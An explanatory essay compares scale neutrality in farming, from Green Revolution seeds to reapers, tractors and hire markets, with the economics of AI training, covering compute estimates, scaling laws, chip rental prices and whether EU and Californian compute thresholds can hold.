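# Scale neutrality in AI and whether compute thresholds can hold

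## What scale neutrality and compute thresholds are

Scale neutrality is a term from agricultural economics. A technology is scale-neutral if small and large operators gain from it in the same proportion, so that a farmer with two hectares and a farmer with two thousand both get, say, a fifth more grain per hectare. The term is useful in artificial intelligence because the European Union and California now regulate AI models partly by compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal rules apply. These thresholds rest on the assumption that only a few rich organisations can train a dangerous model, which would be false if training were scale-neutral.

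### Divisible and indivisible inputs

Economists usually trace scale neutrality to the inputs a technology needs. A divisible input is one that people can buy and use in any amount at about the same price per unit. A smallholder can buy one bag of fertiliser and an estate can buy a thousand, and a kilogram works about as well on either farm. An indivisible input, such as a tractor, is useful only in a large unit. If a tractor costs, say, $60,000, a farmer who ploughs 10 hectares with it has spent $6,000 per hectare, and one who ploughs 300 has spent $200.

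*Technology Adoption*, a set of lecture notes from North Carolina State University, defines an innovation as scale-neutral if it and its complements are divisible across the whole range of outputs. The notes classify water from an existing well as scale-neutral and the well itself as scale-biased. The difference is whether the well has already been paid for.

Even a divisible input may not be scale-neutral, because a farmer's circumstances can also affect how much they gain from it. Seed is about as divisible as an input can be, but *Why new crop technology is not scale-neutral* (Fischer, 2016) disputes the claim that new crop varieties inherently benefit small and large farmers equally.

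A hire market, which rents out the services of an indivisible input, can make that input behave like a divisible one. Lu, Reardon and Zilberman (2015) point out in *Supply Chain Design and Adoption of Indivisible Technology* that farmers who can rent a machine, or pay someone to come and plough, can use the technology without owning it. A farmer with 10 hectares then pays for 10 hectares of ploughing.

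Scale neutrality describes the gain from one new technology. The related idea of returns to scale describes how a whole business's output changes when it increases every input in the same proportion. A bakery has constant returns if doubling its ovens, bakers, floor space and flour exactly doubles the number of loaves it makes. It has increasing returns if it makes more than twice as many loaves, and decreasing returns if it makes fewer than twice as many. In symbols, if f(x) is the output from inputs x and t is any number above 1, returns are constant when f(tx) = t × f(x) and increasing when f(tx) is larger than t × f(x).

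### What training and running a model involve

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, and training sets their values. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into pre-training, which is this prediction task at massive scale, and post-training, which tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

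Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers by a computer chip. FLOP measures an amount of work, but chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

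To estimate the training compute of a model, meaning the total number of operations that went into producing it, researchers multiply three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this as the standard approximation. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

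6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The model is old and serves only to illustrate the calculation. At full rated speed, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 200,000 A100 chips a week.

The European Commission appears to count in the same way. An example from its guidelines, included in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the same figure the rule gives. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on a given token, so a common adjustment is to count only those, as *UberWeb* does.

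Inference uses only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes roughly 8 × 10^14 operations, which an A100 running at its rated speed would complete in less than three seconds (though the parameters would not fit in one A100's memory). Training the model took almost 50 billion times as many operations.

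### The scaling law

Developers pay for runs of that size because of a regularity in the results. As training compute grows, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor, and it falls more and more slowly. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. In a simple form it reads:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The constant A sets the size of the removable part, and the positive exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

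Suppose α is 0.1, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. Using ten times the compute then multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Halving the removable error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute.

Large developers pay ten times as much for each tenfold increase in training compute and get a smaller improvement every time, but they can reach a low loss that small developers cannot. Although anyone can rent a chip for an hour, the computation needed to reach a given loss has to go into a single model, so ten models trained with 10^24 operations each do not match the loss of one trained with 10^25.

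Larger models also need more data, so training compute grows faster than model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates, by one of its three methods, that the optimal amount of training data is about 220 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens for one with a trillion parameters. The larger model has 100 times the parameters but needs about 12,000 times the compute. Another of the paper's methods gives a ratio of about 23,000.

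A developer can deliberately depart from the compute-optimal pairing of model size and training data. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models take less compute to run. These models performed better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget. Meta used extra compute once, during training, to reduce the compute needed each time the models run.

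### Compute thresholds and what they assume

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and is part of a definition of "frontier model" that the California Department of Technology has to review every year. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times the European threshold but well under the Californian one.

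A line like this can keep dangerous models under supervision if four things are true:

1. Dangerous capability needs a great deal of training compute.
2. Few organisations can afford that much.
3. Regulators can see who is using it.
4. The capability does not later become available below the line.

The evidence that capability needs compute is strongest at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances there mainly to growth in training compute, with modest help from shared algorithms and developers' private techniques. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but they accept that none of these correlations is perfect. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre,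 add that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This is awkward for compute thresholds because regulators often fear an individual ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

Compute thresholds depend on dangerous models being too expensive for most buyers, and scale neutrality would break that condition. If training were scale-neutral, as fertiliser is, a developer with a thousandth of a large laboratory's budget would get a thousandth of the benefit. Small runs would also add up, so a group could match a large laboratory's single run with many cheap ones. No minimum outlay would keep ordinary buyers from obtaining a dangerous model. Supervision would also be harder, because no single purchase would be large enough to notice.

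This condition can weaken even if training does not become scale-neutral. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. These estimates use 2024 rental prices that they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. They also cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips, which means the cost of reaching a fixed FLOP threshold falls over time.

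Visibility into compute use depends mostly on the companies that own the chips. They can observe how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, which Heim and Koessler count as one of the main advantages of compute as a measure. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether regulators have the legal authority under the AI Act to make these companies hand over what they observe.

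The danger from models below a compute threshold comes chiefly from better methods, even when those methods are scale-neutral. Suppose a new technique cuts the compute needed for any given result to a tenth for every developer. This improvement is neutral because it leaves each small developer as far behind the leaders, in proportion, as before. But a capability that used to take 5 × 10^25 operations now takes 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Danger depends on the level of capability a developer reaches, whatever its rank. The "Secret Sauce" paper, which attributes performance at the frontier to compute, also finds that algorithmic efficiency compresses capabilities into smaller and cheaper models.

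As a partial answer, Erben and colleagues propose using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They advise against trying to track a fixed level of capability, which better algorithms make steadily harder. Under this approach, what happens below the threshold matters much less, but the aim is also more modest. Regulators get an early look at each new capability and need another way to deal with it once it is cheap.

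### Trainers, runners and buyers

Whether AI is scale-neutral also depends on what an operator does with it. Trainers, such as Meta, produce models. Runners use a finished model for inference on machines they own or rent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), such as Llama 3.1 405B, can become a runner. Buyers send text to someone else's machine and pay for the output, often by the token, so they need neither the chips nor the parameters. A single company can do all three.

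*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the costs that separate these roles: a large investment before the model exists, then a low marginal cost for each additional user. The paper gives this as a reason to expect AI-intensive industries to concentrate in large firms. That inference is natural for trainers, because a developer with more customers can spread the training cost across them. Buyers avoid the upfront investment and can purchase as little or as much use as they want. Those who run an existing model also avoid the training cost, but they still need hardware big enough to hold the whole model, which is a smaller fixed cost.

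Compute thresholds impose duties on those who train models. A person who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to train one, because they can run an existing model or buy its output. Duties on trainers restrain such a person only if every dangerous model comes from a trainer above the threshold and the trainer's precautions still work when someone else uses the model.

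## Seeds, tractors and the economics of farm size

The standard example of a scale-neutral technology is the seed of the Green Revolution, in which farmers across Asia and Latin America planted new varieties of wheat and rice from the 1960s. Breeders developed these varieties from Chinese and Japanese dwarf plants. According to *Technology Adoption*, the short plants did not topple over, put more of their weight into grain and responded well to fertiliser. They also ripened sooner, so farmers could fit more crops into a year.

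Economists called these high-yielding varieties scale-neutral because seed and fertiliser were divisible. The plants also pollinate themselves, so farmers could keep part of one harvest as seed for the next. Tractors and tubewells (drilled wells with pumps) are indivisible, so economists called them scale-biased.

### When a machine pays for itself

In 1966 the economic historian Paul David used this kind of cost to explain why farmers in the United States were slow to adopt the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. They could buy one from 1833, but Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, dates the reaper's first wave of popularity to the mid-1850s. Rhodes (2016) reports in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* that David thought most farms had until then been too small for a reaper to be practical.

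The reasoning fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a machine costs F a year to own, however much land it works. Suppose also that it saves s on each hectare compared with the old method, after paying for fuel and a driver. On a farm of A hectares, the yearly gain from owning it is:

gain = s × A − F

The gain is positive only if A is larger than F/s, which is the break-even farm size.

If the price of the $60,000 tractor from the previous section is spread over ten years, ignoring interest and repairs, F is $6,000. If the tractor saves $60 per hectare each year, the break-even size is 6,000/60, or 100 hectares. A farmer with 10 hectares would save $600 a year and lose $5,400 overall, while one with 300 hectares would save $18,000 and come out $12,000 ahead. Seed and fertiliser have an F close to zero, so their break-even size is too.

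The threshold changes when prices change. If farm wages rise until the tractor saves $120 per hectare, the break-even size falls to 50 hectares, although the tractor hasn't changed. David thought railway building had a similar effect in the Midwest in the 1850s. It raised wages relative to the price of a reaper, so the threshold fell while grain growing was shifting to the region's larger farms. By his figures, the threshold was about 21 acres above the average farm's grain area in 1849–53 and only about 5 acres above it in the next four years.

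Average farm size doesn't show how many farms were above the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, therefore applied David's idea to the whole distribution of farm sizes in Ontario to predict the number of reapers. His estimates followed the machine's actual spread. He also found that improvements in the reaper's design mattered most, followed by the growing scale of farming, and that wages and machine prices, which David had put first, mattered less than either.

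### Hiring instead of buying

David's calculation assumes that a machine works only on its owner's land. Olmstead objected in the 1970s that farmers often shared reapers, so the calculation should include every acre a machine cuts, whoever owns the field. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, supported the objection with extensive new data on early buyers, surprisingly many of whom had small farms. Olmstead and Rhode also found local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services, which they credit with speeding up the machine's spread.

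The example changes if farmers can hire a tractor by the hectare. Suppose one tractor can work 300 hectares a year. Lu and colleagues, in their model of machine hire, set the price per acre equal to the machine's cost divided by the number of acres it can serve, which here gives $6,000/300, or $20 per hectare. A real owner also has to pay interest, move the tractor between farms and accept idle days, so the example uses a hire price of $35 per hectare, with the farmer still paying for fuel and a driver.

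| Farm size | Yearly result of buying | Yearly result of hiring at $35 per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hectares | $5,400 loss | $250 gain |
| 100 hectares | breaks even | $2,500 gain |
| 300 hectares | $12,000 gain | $7,500 gain |

Hiring is profitable whenever the saving per hectare is larger than the hire price, whatever the size of the farm. In the simplest version of Lu and colleagues' model, land quality determines who uses the machine, because better land gains more from it. Farm size still affects who owns the tractor. Buying is better than hiring only above about 171 hectares (6,000/35), so a farmer with 120 hectares, who would have bought a tractor if there were no hire market, does better by hiring.

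Sharing can also explain why small farmers bought machines that looked too big for their farms. A farmer with 60 hectares would lose $2,400 a year on the tractor if she used it only on her own land. If she clears $20 per hectare on her neighbours' land, she recovers the loss after 120 hectares, and the tractor still has unused capacity.

Lu and colleagues give modern examples, such as crews who take combine harvesters across provincial borders in China and traders in Indonesia who spray mango orchards. Their model suggests that independent dealers can run the hire business when farm size and ownership don't affect the gain from the machine. When they do affect it, larger farmers tend to buy the machines and hire them out to smaller ones.

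But a hire market forms only if someone can make money from owning the machine. *Technology Adoption* cites a study of the Philippines in which small mechanical cultivators were unprofitable in most cases at existing prices. Timing is also a problem, because fields in the same district tend to need ploughing or cutting in the same few weeks. According to the notes, a tractor's owner has to use it heavily to cover its cost, which leaves less time for any particular field.

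The historical evidence is also less one-sided than the arithmetic. Pomfret recognised that his model ruled out sharing, but he looked into sharing in Ontario and found nothing there to invalidate his results. Olmstead and Rhode studied a different place and had direct evidence of who bought reapers. Their evidence is better suited to showing whether small farmers could use a reaper, because Pomfret built his model to predict the number of machines.

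### What happened to small farms

*Technology Adoption* reproduces a list of findings by the agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan on how the new seeds spread. Where the new varieties were clearly better than the old ones, 60 to 90 per cent adoption within four years was common. Large farms usually adopted them first, and small farms then caught up. Ruttan found no difference between large and small farms in how much the seeds raised productivity. Small farms sometimes used more fertiliser and pesticide per hectare.

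The notes attribute the delay to learning. Working out how to grow an unfamiliar variety takes about as much effort for one hectare as for a hundred, so learning acts as a small F attached to a divisible input. Unlike a tractor, though, knowledge passes easily between farmers, which may be why the gap closed.

Khan and Maki, in *Relative Efficiency by Farm Size and the Green Revolution in Pakistan*, reached a similar conclusion about wheat and rice in the Indus Basin. They estimated how efficiently farms turned inputs into profit and found that the new seeds outperformed the old ones but that farm size made no difference.

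Studies in poor countries have usually found that small farms produce more per hectare than larger ones. Foster and Rosenzweig (2017), in *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?*, argue that the full relationship is U-shaped, with productivity high on the smallest farms, lower on slightly bigger ones, and rising again on large ones. Most surveys in poor countries miss the rise because they include hardly any large farms. They used a survey of Indian villages, run by the international crop research institute ICRISAT, that deliberately included more large farms.

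Foster and Rosenzweig explain the dip by the cost of hiring workers. A farmer who hires someone for the day pays a fixed amount plus an hourly rate, and they estimate that the fixed amount makes up more than half the daily wage of a man working eight hours. Suppose a full day costs $10, of which $6 is fixed and the rest is 50 cents an hour. An hour of work then costs $1.25 if the job takes all day and $3.50 if it takes two hours. The smallest farms can rely on family labour, and the large ones can offer full days. A farm in between often needs only a few hours of help, which costs more per hour, so its owner may do without. In about a third of the farm operations in the survey, the family hired nobody and did no work off the farm.

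The rise on the right comes from machines. Foster and Rosenzweig calculated the capacity of crop sprayers from the amount of material sprayed and the hours it took. Larger farms used more powerful sprayers, and the implicit rental price per unit of capacity fell as capacity rose. They estimated the best farm size for the available sprayers at 24 acres, or nearly 10 hectares. The average Indian farm was just over 3 acres.

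This is a problem for the hire-market argument, because hiring divides a machine's time without making the machine smaller. A farmer with one hectare can hire a large tractor for an hour, but may not have room to turn it around. Foster and Rosenzweig cite French agriculture ministry documents suggesting that a tractor needed a plot of at least 1.5 to 2 hectares. So even where every farmer can hire some machine, a large farm can use larger ones, whose capacity is cheaper.

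Foster and Rosenzweig (2022) calculate that if all Indian farms were at the minimum scale needed to get the most from the land, there would be 82 per cent fewer farms and income per farm worker would be 68 per cent higher. These figures come from a simulation that estimates the best scale from one type of machine, so they are much less certain than the U-shape itself. *Revisiting Farm Size Productivity Relationship Based on Relatively Large Range Farm Sizes* offers some independent support from Kenya. It reports that farms of 20 to 70 hectares are substantially more productive than those under 5 hectares, and that mechanisation explains at least part of the difference on maize fields.

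A U-shaped relationship between farm size and whole-farm productivity could exist even if every farm had gained equally from the new seeds. To find out whether the seeds contributed to it, Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed more than 5,000 Indian farm households from 1971 to 1999. At the start, productivity fell as farm size increased, but by the end of the century the relationship was U-shaped. Batabyal (2025), in *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*, adds that the relationship was still nearly linear in 1982 and that productivity in 1999 was lowest at around two hectares.

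Chandio and Bevis compared places where the new varieties had spread to different extents, and concluded that the seeds seem to have driven the change. As the varieties spread, large farms hired more labour and bought more machinery than mid-sized ones. If this is right, seeds, a divisible input, made indivisible inputs such as machinery more valuable, and the farms that could afford both gained an advantage.

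The change in the shape of the relationship between farm size and productivity is better established than its cause. Batabyal's first summary of the research says the results strongly suggest a link between the seeds and the U-shape, but the second, *What Did The Green Revolution in India Do To Farm Size-Productivity Relationship?* (Batabyal, 2026), calls the statistical evidence relatively weak. Machinery could also have spread for other reasons, and *Technology Adoption* mentions several, including cheap government credit and rising wages.

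Other Indian data show the productivity advantage of small farms fading. *Testing Productivity and Farm Size Relationship in India*, by Singh, Gaurav and Mishra, uses four decades of the ICRISAT village surveys. Smaller farms were significantly more productive in 1975–84 and in 2001–08, but in 2009–14 the difference was no longer significant after controlling for household characteristics. A straight line fitted to U-shaped data can be almost flat, so this result neither confirms nor rules out the U-shaped relationship that Foster and Rosenzweig found.

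*Farming on the Margin* finds that high-yielding seed varieties increased the number of very small farms in Indian districts and left the number of large ones unchanged, which lowered average farm size. It attributes the increase to more productive land, which encouraged families to divide small farms further. Chandio and Bevis find that the Green Revolution may also have made the smallest farms less likely to grow into medium-sized ones. Very small farms could evidently use the seeds but had more trouble reaching the size at which machines are profitable.

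### Why divisibility is not enough

Fischer disputes that new crops are inherently scale-neutral. She thinks the Green Revolution helped small farmers in Asia mainly because of political commitment. She also argues that crop biology affects who can benefit, which studies of adoption often overlook. Her main concern is Africa, where supporters of new varieties expect smallholders to gain from crops that were not developed for their conditions.

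Farmers who grow hybrid maize usually buy fresh seed every season, because the next generation loses much of the hybrid's advantage. Growers of the new wheat and rice could save grain from the last harvest instead. Hybrid maize seed is just as divisible, but it suits farmers with regular cash better than those without. Fischer argues that genetically modified crops in their current form have continued the shift that hybrids began, away from the way smallholders farm.

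Water and credit can have the same effect. The dwarf varieties did best on well-watered land, so a farmer without irrigation might need a tubewell before the seed was worth buying. Suppose seed and fertiliser together add $100 per hectare after their own cost, but only on irrigated land, and a tubewell costs $400 a year. The seed, fertiliser and well together then pay only on farms larger than 400/100, or 4 hectares, by the same formula as for the tractor. If a neighbour with a well sells water for $50 per hectare, a farm of any size gains $50 per hectare, provided the water can reach it.

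*Technology Adoption* reports that lack of credit holds farmers back even when an input is divisible and cheap to start using, and suggests that part of the reason may be the lumpy inputs used alongside it. A smallholder can afford a bag of seed but perhaps not the well that goes with it. Subsidised loans didn't seem to help much, often because large landowners captured them.

Small farms in Asia did catch up in adopting the seeds, and Khan and Maki found no effect of farm size on efficiency in the Indus Basin. Fischer's argument doesn't overturn this evidence, but it does undermine the idea that these results were a property of the seed and that other farmers would get them simply by buying it.

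A different objection applies even if every farm gets the same proportional gain. Rodgers (1985), in *On the Nonneutrality of Neutral Technological Change in Agriculture*, considers farmers who are barely breaking even. In his model, a new technology costs nothing, every farm adopts it at once, and every farm's output rises by the same percentage. The extra food lowers the price, and the effect on the struggling farms depends on how far the price falls.

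Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1 per cent. If output rises by 10 per cent and e stays constant, each farm's revenue is multiplied by:

1.1^(1 − 1/e)

If e is 1, the lower price cancels out the larger harvest and revenue stays the same. If e is 0.5, revenue falls by about 9 per cent, so farms that were breaking even lose money and some close. If e is 2, revenue rises by about 5 per cent, so the same farms become profitable and new ones open. Rodgers concludes that a scale-neutral technology is neutral for break-even farms only when e is exactly 1.

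He concludes, awkwardly for governments that want to help small farmers, that even a technology designed for small farms can push them out if demand is inelastic, while one that favours large farms can help small farms if demand is elastic enough. Farms selling only to a protected home market face less elastic demand than farms competing internationally, so the same invention could ruin farmers in a protected market and help those who compete abroad.

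Assuming that everyone adopts at once makes the outcome for small farms look too good. They often adopted later, and a late adopter may have to sell the same harvest as before at a lower price. In Lu and colleagues' model, machinery similarly benefits consumers and larger adopters but may hurt farmers who don't adopt it.

Rodgers's argument also means that a shrinking number of farms is poor evidence of scale bias. Small operators can disappear from a sector because prices fell, even if the technology worked as well for them as for large ones.

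### Three questions to ask of any technology

Before calling a technology scale-neutral, then, it makes sense to ask:

1. **Can people divide the input?** The test is whether a small amount does a proportionate share of the work. A kilogram of seed does, and so, apparently, does AI output that customers buy by the token. A tenth of a tractor does nothing.
2. **If not, can people hire it?** There has to be an owner who can make money from hiring it out, and the job has to be one that a small user can do in a small piece. Anyone can rent computer chips by the hour, for example, but that makes a job affordable only if the job itself is small enough.
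3. **Are the inputs that go with it divisible?** Seed that needs a well has the well's break-even size, unless someone nearby sells water. The same goes for anything else a user must have before the technology works, including the time it takes to learn how to use it.

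## What a frontier training run costs and whether it can be divided

Developers can rent AI chips by the hour, much as farmers hire tractors by the hectare, and the largest developers rent them too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. Epoch AI also reports that SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A small developer can therefore use part of a data centre without buying one, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computing a frontier training run needs.

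### What chip time costs

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that developers still rent in large numbers, is a common yardstick. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives its median list price in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 an hour when reserved in advance. The reserved price is about 17 per cent lower, though some of the difference may arise because the two medians cover different providers. Chip time is therefore very divisible compared with the tractor in the earlier example, which cost 30 times as much per hectare on the small farm as on the large one. The choice of provider can affect the price far more than reserving does. On a single day, Sarı found list prices from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

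Large customers usually negotiate a contract instead of paying the list price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. List prices have also risen. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

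These increases run against the long-term trend that Heim and Koessler described, in which a dollar buys more operations every year. Switching to newer chips saves little at current list prices. Nvidia's B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100 on paper, but its median on-demand price, $7.99, is also about twice as high. The shortage may pass, but while it lasts, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold is rising.

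A shortage also makes chip time less divisible, so a small developer may pay nearly the same price per hour as a large one and still have to wait. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers had sold out. Some of the biggest had stopped renting out single servers. Meanwhile, AI laboratories were signing four- and five-year contracts for blocks of 24,000 or more of Nvidia's newer chips.

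### From operations to dollars

To convert training compute into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.

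| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $3.26 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $230,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 6.9 million | $14 million | $23 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 69 million | $140 million | $230 million |

Two dollars was roughly the going rate in 2024, and $3.26 is the median reserved price from November 2026. The costs depend heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for most training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 20 per cent, every cost in the table would double. Even without that adjustment, the costs at $3.26 are more than three times Heim and Koessler's estimates of $7 million and $70 million, which they called optimistic.

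The cost per operation is the same in every row, as the cost per kilogram would be for fertiliser. A university department could pay for the smallest run out of a research grant, but the largest is a serious investment even for a well-funded company.

A developer can't get around this by renting a few chips for many years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who is still in a very long run. At the speed assumed above, finishing in nine months takes about 11 H100s for 10^23 operations, 1,100 for 10^25 and 11,000 for 10^26.

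GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was one of the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. The actual cost is probably somewhere in the middle, because either extreme would require all three figures to be at the same end of their ranges.

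### Why small runs do not add up

Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, treats the scaling law as a production function, which is the economist's term for a formula that relates inputs to output. The version he discusses separates the two things that compute pays for, a larger model and more training data:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. As before, L is the loss and E is the floor. Suppose a developer gets ten times the compute and divides it evenly, so N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The part of the loss that depends on model size then falls by 32 per cent, and the part that depends on data falls by 28 per cent.

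Diminishing returns like these usually favour spreading an input around. Ten tonnes of fertiliser produce more grain on ten fields than on one, because each field responds most to the first tonne and the harvests add up. The abilities of small models don't add up in this way, because the models share roughly the same weaknesses, although pooling their answers may help on some tasks.

This is why diminishing returns have not stopped companies from spending more. Kasy argues that any company that wanted to dominate the industry had to acquire massive amounts of compute and data, because clever algorithms alone would not be enough. He also says the race made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete. That fits the cost of the largest models, though a university can still afford a training run of 10^23 operations.

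Kasy expects data to be the more fundamental limit in the end. If the amount of training data can't grow, extra compute reduces only the part of the loss that depends on model size. If that part and the part that depends on data start out equal, even an unlimited budget could remove no more than half of the reducible loss. Rich developers would get less for their money, and smaller ones would find it easier to stay close. Developers are trying to avoid this limit by generating synthetic data, but that takes compute and so again favors those who have more of it. Kasy doubts that such methods can overcome the limit.

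### What the final run leaves out

The costs given so far are for the final run, which produces the released model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an Epoch estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but add that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs developers need to reach a workable design. Developers also use compute to generate data and to train models they never release.

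Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, the shares were 22.6 per cent of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million for Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and would be about 12 per cent without its video models.

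These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs and idle time. Still, if a developer budgets only for the final run, experiments will use up the money long before that run starts.

Total development compute can grow while final runs shrink. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing GPT-5 as a whole.

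Epoch AI also broke down total spending at three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two:

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
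| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |

Networking doesn't have its own row because the price of renting chips often includes it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the links between servers made up 9 to 13 per cent of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent.

Data is harder to price. Developers used to be able to copy much of it from the web for free, but Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collection software. They think this favours large technology companies, which hold huge amounts of their users' text, photos and videos. This user data is like an indivisible input, because a company has to run a popular service before it can collect any.

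The reported cost of a training run depends heavily on which expenses are counted. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, at a time when OpenAI was spending billions. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to its technical report, the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and the cost of buying data or hardware.

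The figure is unsurprising as the price of a final run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At $2 per GPU-hour and the H100 speed used above, that would cost about $4.6 million. If the final run used the same share of development compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total development compute would cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek hasn't published its share.

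DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 should therefore be compared with the $130 million to $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5's final run, not with OpenAI's annual budget. V3 still cost far less, mostly because DeepSeek used far fewer operations to train it.

A company that follows others may also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that it can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, so final runs should take up more of its compute budget. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't show whether followers save much. Knowledge from experiments can in principle spread much as knowledge of a new wheat variety did, but every developer still has to pay for its own final run.

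### Fixed costs and the number of developers

Korinek and Vipra distinguish the large fixed cost of pre-training from the smaller fixed cost of adapting the model to each area of use and the low variable cost of running it. Leaving adaptation aside for the moment, the average cost of a unit of output is:

average cost = F/Q + c

F is the fixed cost, Q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of producing one more. Suppose F is $1 billion and c is $2 per million tokens. A developer that sells 10 trillion tokens has an average cost of $102 per million, while one that sells a hundred times as many has an average cost of $3. Even with the same model and chips, the smaller developer can't match the larger one's price without losing money.

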